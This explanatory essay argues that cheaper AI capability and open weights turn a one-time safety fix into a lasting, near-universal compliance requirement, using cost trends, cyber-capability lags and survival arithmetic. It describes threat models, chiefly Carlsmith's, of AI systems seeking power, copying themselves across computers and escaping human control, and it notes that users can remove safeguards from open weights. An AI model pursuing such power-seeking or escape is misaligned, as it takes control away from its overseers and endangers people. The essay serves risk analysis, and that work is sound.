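# Why cheaper AI capability may turn a one-time safety fix into a permanent global requirement

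## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, either because people use AI to do enormous harm or because they lose control of it. Many plans for avoiding this focus on a few companies and governments because only they can afford to build the most capable systems. Under these plans, the problem is solved if those few take enough care or if one of them finds a dependable way to make powerful AI safe.

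One objection to safety precautions that bind only the leading AI developers is that many others will later be able to do, for much less money, what the leaders can do today. The precautions would then fail to cover a growing number of people who could cause the same disaster. Unless something permanently removes the danger, safety would depend on almost everyone holding back indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, uses a version of this argument to call for drastic early action. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applies similar reasoning to dangerous technology in general.

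An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. A model has open weights when its developer has published them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than any human expert at practically all of that work. An "actor" here is any state, company, group or person that could build, obtain or run an AI system.

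### What "correction" means

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power works in the real world.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
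3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

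Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021 was about 5 per cent, which rose to more than 10 per cent in an update of May 2022.

Correction, in Carlsmith's sense, happens when people notice an AI system trying to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended, and prevent it. It comes between the fourth premise, in which AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth, in which people lose control for good. People can recover from a disaster of that size, and the fifth premise comes true only if their efforts to stop the systems fail. Correction is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

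Carlsmith thinks correction might well succeed. Serious incidents would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and sufficiently frightening ones to worldwide bans. Two loose precedents are that several countries cut back nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that human cloning has not taken off, although a simple look at the incentives might have suggested it would.

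Carlsmith argues that an adequate response must not only stop one dangerous system but also keep the problem from coming back. That probably means dealing with at least one of its causes: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy risky systems, or the number of actors in a position to take the risk. Once some actors can build such systems, the number who can will tend to grow unless someone works to prevent it. Even if most of them are careful, a few may be overconfident, greedy, or beyond the reach of any regulator. Carlsmith adds that if alignment turns out to be easy, everyone's systems will tend to be safe, and the number of builders will matter much less.

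The objection from cost needs a broader notion of correction than this. Carlsmith writes about AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, a later Carlsmith essay, gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. If the AI does as the cult wishes, it has not "gone rogue", because its makers intended the result. The cult matters as much as a careless laboratory to the question of what happens when a dangerous capability becomes cheap. Correction therefore has to include whatever society does to stop a dangerous AI development before it becomes a catastrophe, whether the AI is out of control or doing what someone intends.

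### Who must act, and for how long

Who has to make a correction and how long they have to keep it up are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A treaty that binds every country for five years is broad but short. A promise never to publish a certain set of weights has no end date, even if only one company makes it.

Carlsmith distinguishes several standards that are stricter than "solving" alignment. Permanent safety means that the world is secure forever against AI systems taking control. Near-term safety covers only a loosely defined period, something like the first few decades after the first superintelligence. Fully competitive safety means that an actor can continue building more powerful systems safely while keeping pace with rivals who take hardly any care. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment requires none of the three, so one actor could solve it and the world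 could still lose control soon afterwards.

Proposals to slow AI down raise the same two questions. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone, such as a leading company spending its head start on safety work, from restraint that several actors exercise together. It also argues that lasting restraint is better understood as a set of rules that apply afresh at each new level of capability than as a single pause during which researchers fix the problem. Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

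A one-time correction is a fix that keeps working without further restraint by other actors. A continuing requirement is a safety condition that every actor it covers must meet again every year. Either can involve few or many actors, as two cases from outside AI show.

Eradicating smallpox was largely a one-time correction, although it needed help from almost everywhere. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign, the disease killed 2 million people in 43 countries. Health workers aimed to vaccinate 80 per cent of the population, while special teams tracked down and contained outbreaks. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. After two more years of searching, WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, and countries could then stop vaccinating and drop their quarantine measures. The campaign cost about $300 million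 between 1967 and 1980, according to WHO's *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication* (2010), and saves more than $1 billion a year.

"Largely" is needed because the virus still exists. WHO's *Smallpox* reports that two laboratories keep it, one in the United States and one in Russia, and that WHO maintains an emergency stockpile of vaccine. A 2007 resolution calls for both laboratories to be inspected every two years. Even this small continuing requirement has been hard to meet on schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no inspection of the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023. The requirement may also grow. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, mentions concern that someone could reconstruct the virus. The WHO secretariat has told WHO's Executive Board that the risk of smallpox returning keeps changing, and that advances in synthetic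 biology bring dangers as well as benefits. If many laboratories could rebuild the virus, guarding the two that now hold it would no longer be enough.

Fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, is the opposite case. At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,810 tonnes that could go into weapons, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts. Plutonium-239 takes 24,100 years to decay by half, according to *What is plutonium*, a page by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), so whoever holds the material has to guard it indefinitely. International inspectors safeguard only roughly 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, by IPFM's figures.

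A permanent fix exists for part of the stock, since a state can dilute highly enriched uranium until it is useless for a bomb. The United States and Russia eliminated some of their weapons material after the Cold War, but IPFM describes that effort as stalled. The United States ended its programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium agreement that October. India and Pakistan still produce material for weapons.

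The work of guarding has not tapered off either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, and nearly 8 per cent of them probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The 147 incidents reported for 2024 were in line with the historical average, according to the IAEA (2025). These figures cover all radioactive material, a far wider class than bomb material, so they don't measure how often the ingredients of a weapon go missing. They do suggest that radioactive material still needs guarding after three decades of vigilance.

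Eradicating smallpox required almost everyone's help, but only for a limited time. Fissile material has to be guarded permanently, mainly by the states that hold it. The worry is that keeping cheap AI safe would take an effort as widely shared as the smallpox campaign and as permanent as guarding fissile material.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. After a dangerous capability first appears, the cost of reproducing it falls.
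2. The set of actors who can reach it therefore grows.
3. Unless something prevents it, some actor in that set will misuse the capability or lose control of it.
4. One such failure is enough for a catastrophe.
5. No defence contains the failure.

So safety needs either near-universal compliance that lasts, or a change that removes the danger for good.

"Capability" in step 1 means a fixed level of ability, such as being able to do a particular dangerous thing. Step 1 is about the price of matching what the leaders could do some years ago. An actor can reach that level and still be far behind what the leaders can do now. Step 2 is about diffusion, the usual word for the spread of a capability from the actor who first had it to others.

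"Compliance" means that an actor either leaves the capability alone or uses it only under safeguards that work. Because of steps 1 and 2, compliance has to last and to spread to more actors. At first only a few leaders need to comply, because nobody else could cause the catastrophe by refusing. Each time the cost falls, more actors have to comply, and everyone who can still reach the capability has to keep complying.

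Steps 4 and 5 are the reason compliance has to be nearly universal. Step 4 concerns how much harm a failure would do if nobody resisted, and step 5 adds that resistance would not work. Societies tolerate some burglary and fraud because each offence does limited harm and the police and courts deal with many of them afterwards. A rule that 99 per cent of people obey is therefore usually a success, but it fails if any member of the remaining 1 per cent can cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop once it has begun. Step 4 also has a slower version. Carlsmith points out that many small, uncoordinated failures could add up to a catastrophe even if no single system caused it. Wide compliance would still be necessary in that case, but one careless actor could no longer cause the catastrophe alone.

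A one-time correction, the alternative in the conclusion, is a change that removes the danger for good. It might be an alignment method so cheap and reliable that even careless developers use it, or an intervention after which nobody can build the dangerous systems.

Steps 1 and 2 are both empirical, but the "therefore" in step 2 holds only if cost is what keeps actors out. Researchers can check step 1 by tracking whether the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. For step 2, something other than cost might keep actors out, such as limited access to chips. Carlsmith notes that a handful of companies, such as ASML and TSMC, are critical to the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, which gives governments a point of control, while improvements in algorithms are much harder to monitor or restrict.

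Step 3 is a forecast about behaviour. The history of other dangerous technologies and the record of how people use existing AI are both relevant evidence, but no such record can strictly justify the word "will". The forecast also depends on the time period, since an event that is unlikely in any one year may be close to certain over a century.

Steps 4 and 5 are assumptions about how a catastrophe that has never happened would unfold against defences that may not exist yet. Tests and smaller incidents can make these assumptions more or less believable, but anyone who uses the argument today has to take them partly on trust.

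## How a dangerous capability gets cheaper and reaches more actors

The first two steps of the argument are that a dangerous capability gets cheaper and that more actors can therefore reach it. The evidence that costs fall is strong, although estimates of how fast vary widely. There is also good evidence that powerful models soon reach the public, but it is less clear how many people could do serious harm with them.

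### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. That cost falls because better hardware provides more computing operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. They call this combination compute efficiency.

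A longer version of the paper, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), expresses this as two functions. Spending i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h is the price-performance of hardware. Training with b operations gives performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Compute efficiency, f_c, puts one inside the other:

p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same spending buys better performance each year. A given level of performance therefore costs less, and more actors can afford it (the access effect). An actor with a fixed budget also gets a better model than before (the performance effect).

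Image classifiers, programs that recognise what is in a picture, are an early example of falling training costs. Training one to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

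Pilz and colleagues then follow a single capability through three groups of actors. Large compute investors, such as the leading AI companies, reach it first. Companies with smaller budgets reach it later without increasing their spending, and individuals and academic groups reach it last. By then the large investors have more advanced capabilities. The model therefore predicts that a dangerous capability will spread while the leaders stay ahead.

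The prediction makes three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that the first two understate the leaders' advantage, because leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries private. The third understates how quickly capabilities spread, because an actor can often get a model that someone else trained.

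Not every dangerous capability has to start with the biggest spenders. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention such specialised biological tools as a possible exception to their rule.

### How fast costs fall

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach $1 million in log(100) / log(r) years. That is about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, and two years if they fall tenfold.

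A recent newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI reviews the evidence on software, meaning better algorithms and better training data. Its author's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Cheaper hardware comes on top of this. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or 1.4 times a year. Multiplying the two gives a rough range for cost:

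| Software progress per year | Fall in training cost per year, with hardware | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 2.8× | 4.4 years |
| 10× (best guess) | 14× | 1.7 years |
| 50× (high end) | 71× | 1.1 years |

The individual studies differ as much as this range suggests. Two studies in the Epoch AI essay, from 2024 and 2025, estimate software progress at threefold a year. Another 2025 study estimates sixfold, tenfold or twentyfold, depending on the method, and a fourth estimates twentyfold.

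Part of the problem is a shortage of data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and most tests become too easy for new models before anyone can follow a trend over many years. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track the smallest training run that reaches it, but this may leave them with only a few data points. Others fit a statistical model, which requires assumptions that may be false. In an earlier paper, the essay's author assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time. A critic calculated that this assumption might have made the paper's estimate of the rate up to nine times too high.

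Researchers also disagree about what the studies measure. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data, including text written by stronger models. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model and leave out the compute used to train the stronger one. The new model's developer does save compute, but only because someone else already trained the stronger model.

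Some improvements work well only in large training runs. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the trend held up to 10^23 operations, around the size of leading training runs in the study's data, the transformer would need over 20,000 times less, but that is far beyond the scale the researchers tested. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found a similar pattern. Three improvements that help at any size together cut the compute for a small language model by a factor of about 3.5, whereas improvements that depend on scale can cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

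If this is right, costs may not fall at a steady rate. A capability that takes a huge training run could get cheaper quickly, then more slowly once a modest run is enough. For example, the fall from $100 million to $1 million might take two years, and the fall from $1 million to $10,000 might take much longer. Scale-dependent improvements would also strengthen the performance effect for the biggest spenders. Josephson adds that developers need a lot of compute to discover and test such improvements, although rivals may be able to copy them afterwards.

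Even the low end of the range supports step 1, since a twofold fall each year compounds to about a thousandfold in a decade. The uncertainty matters more for planning, because one year's warning requires very different policies from four years' warning.

### Getting a model without training it

Few actors need to wait for training to become cheap, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can get its capabilities by paying only to run it. Pilz and colleagues call this form of diffusion irreversible. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor use, ban customers and withdraw the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes them permanently gives up those options, and users can often remove the remaining safeguards.

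Open-weight models can be expensive to use. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a high-end gaming graphics card holds. Most people who want to use a model of that size have to rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model.

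Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another shortcut. In an early example that the Epoch AI essay cites, the model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A company can do this without the consent of the stronger model's developer. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts to train their own models. In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers doing the same to American models generally.

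It is hard to know how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the two chairs want American firms to stop relying on Chinese models. The Epoch AI essay says distillation probably helped DeepSeek nearly match an OpenAI model within months, but also cites an argument that other factors contributed. Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself take the copier beyond the original. It also requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so a company can largely prevent it by never letting outsiders use the model.

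A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once. How far the capability spreads then depends on the thief. A government would probably keep a stolen model secret, which adds one actor, while someone who posted the weights online would add everyone who could run them. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week.

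Running a model has also become cheaper. UK AISI gave several models a simulated attack on a company network and compared what they cost at advertised prices. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model. But an attacker could run about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, so they may not need the best model.

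### How soon frontier performance becomes public

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to find when a closed model, one whose weights are private, first matched the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before that date, and the best closed model now scored 368. When Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

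Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. All these figures count from a closed model's public release. Companies may have had equally good models in-house before then, so open-weight models may trail the true frontier by longer than this.

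For a dangerous capability, how far open-weight models lag in that capability matters more than how far they lag on average. Cyberattack is the best-studied case. UK AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that one of the same models matched the cyber skills of a closed model from four months earlier, though its general ability was about six months behind.

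Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Anthropic's researchers give a shorter gap for building sophisticated cyberattack tools. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build such tools unaided. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders months of extra time rather than years.

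These measurements don't show a clear trend. The lag UK AISI measured in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the general lag Epoch AI measured grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. On every measure, though, the lag is much shorter than the one to four years in the table of training costs. Most new actors now get frontier capabilities from published weights rather than through cheap training.

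The same performance takes longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. So a new capability has tended to reach well-equipped organisations within a few months and home computers within about a year.

American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems, according to the House chairs' report of 20 November 2026. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. Neither company had paid the developers or signed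 an agreement with them.

The chairs worry mainly about security and dependence on China, and the companies they investigated used the models for ordinary commercial purposes. Their findings still matter for step 2 because they show how hard it is to count the actors who have a capability. A user can download a model, rename it and build it into another product without any sale or contract to record it. To enforce a rule on everyone with a given capability, regulators would first have to find them.

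### Will cheap models catch up with the best?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson predict that low-budget models will eventually come close to the best ones. They imagine two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. One never raises it, and the other multiplies it by 3.6 every year. Both use the same kind of data and benefit from better chips and algorithms (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026).

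The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers have found that loss falls with compute roughly as E + A/C^α. Here C is compute, adjusted for better algorithms, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants. Suppose that technical progress multiplies the small developer's C by g each year. The large developer's C then grows by 3.6g, and in this simplified form the gap between them after t years is

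(A/C₀^α) × [1/g^(αt) − 1/(3.6g)^(αt)]

where C₀ is the compute that both start with. The gap is zero at first. It widens because the second term in the brackets shrinks faster than the first. Eventually both terms approach zero and the gap closes, even though one developer is by then spending thousands of times as much as the other.

The weak point is the link between loss and what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues note that abilities sometimes appear suddenly after a small increase in compute, so two models with almost the same loss could differ in the ability that matters. The MIT researchers are unsure whether their result would hold for new training methods or for models that learn from synthetic data and go beyond imitating people. They also note that a small advantage can be decisive in contests between opponents, which would include a cyberattack on a defended network.

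Recent tests of Kimi K3 show that a general score can be misleading. On the index that Raschka used, it was 95 days behind the frontier at release. But UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model that learns from another's answers could pick up its common skills more easily than its rarest ones. Yet GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, came out within weeks of that test, and Kimi K3's weakness turned out to be a poor guide to what GLM-5.3 could do.

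Step 2 concerns a fixed level of capability, so it can hold even if cheap models never catch up with the best ones. The gap between them matters more for defence, because leaders who stay well ahead may be able to use their better models to protect everyone else.

### The cost of doing harm

The cost of using an AI model to cause a catastrophe includes obtaining the model, running it, and paying for everything else the plan requires, such as expertise, equipment and avoiding the police. Falling AI prices directly reduce only the first two costs. If everything else costs $5 million, a fall in the cost of obtaining and running the model from $100 million to $1 million cuts the total from $105 million to $6 million. A further fall to $10,000 cuts the total only to about $5 million.

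Running costs depend on how many copies of the model the plan needs. Pilz and colleagues note that an actor's compute limits how many copies it can run at once, so a large company can run far more than an individual with the same weights. At UK AISI's prices, 10,000 long attempts at a network attack would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2, which a criminal group or a small state could afford but most individuals could not. If a weaker model were good enough, the same number of attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $12,000.

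Skill is another barrier, especially tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that training a powerful model takes talented engineers as well as money. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need those engineers, but may still lack the laboratory experience to make a pathogen. How much protection that lack of experience gives depends on how well a model can teach the missing skills or do the work itself, which is likely to change as models improve.

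Physical materials are harder to replace. Even perfect instructions for a nuclear weapon do not supply the enriched uranium. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that people who know how to make a dangerous pathogen still cannot get what they need. Where such controls work, the number of people with a capable model could grow a thousandfold while the number who could use it for a biological attack grew far less.

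Cyberattacks have much less of this protection, because an attacker may need little more than a model and a computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could carry out one harmful task for about $1,000 of compute. That task is far from a catastrophe, but the result shows that for some kinds of harm, running the model is already most of the total cost.

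The same may be true of a system that escapes human control. Its builder needs no weapons expertise, rare materials or wish to hurt anyone, so once the system is affordable, little else prevents the harm. Pilz and colleagues consider a case in which the leading developers recognise that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable and choose not to deploy it. Falling costs would still enable more actors to build one, increasing the risk that somebody eventually would.

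## How a growing number of actors turns one fix into a continuing requirement

When a dangerous capability gets cheap, a rule that nearly everyone obeys may still leave as many dangerous actors as there were when the capability was expensive and there was no rule. A short calculation shows how strict the rule has to become and when it could safely end.

### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose N actors can reach the capability. A share c of them comply, and for simplicity compliant actors never cause a catastrophe. The other N(1 − c) actors are unbound. Each unbound actor has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year, regardless of what the others do, so it gets through the year harmlessly with probability 1 − p. The world avoids catastrophe for T years only if every unbound actor gets through every one of those years. The probabilities therefore multiply:

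survival = (1 − p)^(N(1 − c)T)

If p = 0.1 per cent and T = 50 years, five actors with no compliance give an exponent of 250 and a 78 per cent chance of survival. This p is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If the capability gets cheaper until 5,000 actors can reach it, and 99 per cent of them comply, 50 remain unbound and the chance of survival drops to 8 per cent. Returning to 78 per cent requires 99.9 per cent compliance, which leaves five actors unbound again.

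More generally, leaving only K actors unbound takes a compliance rate of 1 − K/N. Every row of this table leaves five unbound, so every row gives the same 78 per cent chance over 50 years:

| Actors who can reach the capability | Share who must comply |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9995% |

In the last row, regulators can miss at most five actors in a million. With open-weight models, they may not know how many actors there are.

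When p is small, the chance of survival is roughly e^(−N(1 − c)pT), so it depends only on the product of the number of unbound actors, their yearly risk and the number of years. Cutting each unbound actor's yearly risk tenfold helps as much as cutting their number tenfold. If p were 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent compliance would give a 78 per cent chance of survival. A safety method cheap enough for careless developers to use could therefore replace much enforcement.

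### When the requirement is permanent

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. In the example, five unbound actors produce a hazard rate of about 0.5 per cent. If that rate never changes, the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent after a century, 8 per cent after five centuries and less than 1 per cent after a thousand years. Stricter compliance slows the decline but cannot stop it while any unbound actor remains, because any constant hazard rate above zero eventually makes catastrophe certain.

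A falling hazard rate need not make catastrophe inevitable. Suppose the rate starts at 1 per cent a year and falls smoothly, halving every ten years. Added up over all future time, the hazard comes to 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144, with half of that in the first ten years. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then e^(−0.144), or about 87 per cent.

A falling hazard rate keeps the long-run chance of survival above zero only if it falls fast enough. For example, a rate could also start at 1 per cent a year but drop to half of that after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on. The rate approaches zero, but its sum over time grows without limit, so the chance of survival still tends to zero. It is 63 per cent after a thousand years and 32 per cent after a million.

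A temporary regime can therefore be enough if something else then brings the hazard rate down. Suppose governments keep the number of unbound actors at five for 50 years. After that, a new defence makes the hazard rate halve every ten years without anyone's compliance. The chance of never having a catastrophe is about 72 per cent. If the regime ends after 50 years and there is no such defence, all 5,000 actors become unbound at once, and the chance of surviving even one more year is below 1 per cent.

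The philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a forum post, quotes his explanation from his book *The Precipice*. If all existential risks together came to 1 per cent per century and stayed there, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent. Ord thinks a steady fall may be easier than it sounds, because some measures, such as institutions for managing these risks, also make many later centuries safer, and because humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. The post adds that a constant risk would also meet the goal if it were tiny and the future were finite. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 per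 cent over a trillion years.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the time of perils hypothesis, the view that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad doubts that we can assume this drop, and mainly argues against the claim that reducing today's risk has astronomical value. In Thorstad's model, that claim holds only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two perilous centuries, but only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten.

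People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, which by the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, so anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why. One proposed reason is that humanity will grow wiser, which Thorstad finds too vague to support a large drop. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to control all life on Earth.

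Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a more detailed, economic reason in a 2020 paper. He argued that people may now have the technology to destroy the world but not yet be rich enough to want to spend much on safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so risk could rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the greatest fears concern technology. He also objects that it assumes society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety.

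*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, adds that faster technological development can also bring technical solutions sooner, which partly answers the first objection. The second is harder to answer when thousands of actors can cause a catastrophe, because a planner can choose to spend more on safety for a whole society, but nobody makes that choice for everyone who has downloaded a model. Even the 2020 paper acknowledges that under some conditions an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

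Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. The hazard rate could therefore still fall, but Thorstad's doubts mean that anyone who proposes a temporary regime should be able to say what will take its place.

### One dangerous step or many

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum page gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

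A constant state risk produces a survival curve that keeps falling over time. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats a transition risk, also called a step risk, as a hazard concentrated in a single moment. The curve drops once and then stays level if there is no other danger. Many plans for AI safety assume this second curve, in which the world gets through the arrival of superintelligence and is then safe.

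If falling costs let more actors build a superintelligence, there may be more than one step. Suppose that each actor who builds one runs an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one actor builds it and nobody else ever has to run the same risk, the chance of survival is 95 per cent. If fifty actors each build their own, the chance is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. Spread over several decades, those fifty steps would look much like a state risk. The overall risk therefore depends on whether the first success makes the later steps safe or prevents them.

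Delay can have a state risk of its own. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. It finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, considering only the interests of people who already exist. But a patient has the operation only once. If other actors will keep building superintelligences of their own, the risk from the first one is only part of the total risk.

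### Best-shot and weakest-link problems

Safety from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out from its benefits. People often contribute too little to public goods because they hope to benefit from what others do. The severity of this problem depends on how individual efforts combine.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways individual contributions might determine the amount of a public good. The standard assumption was that the amount is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest single contribution, so one success is enough for everybody. Under a weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

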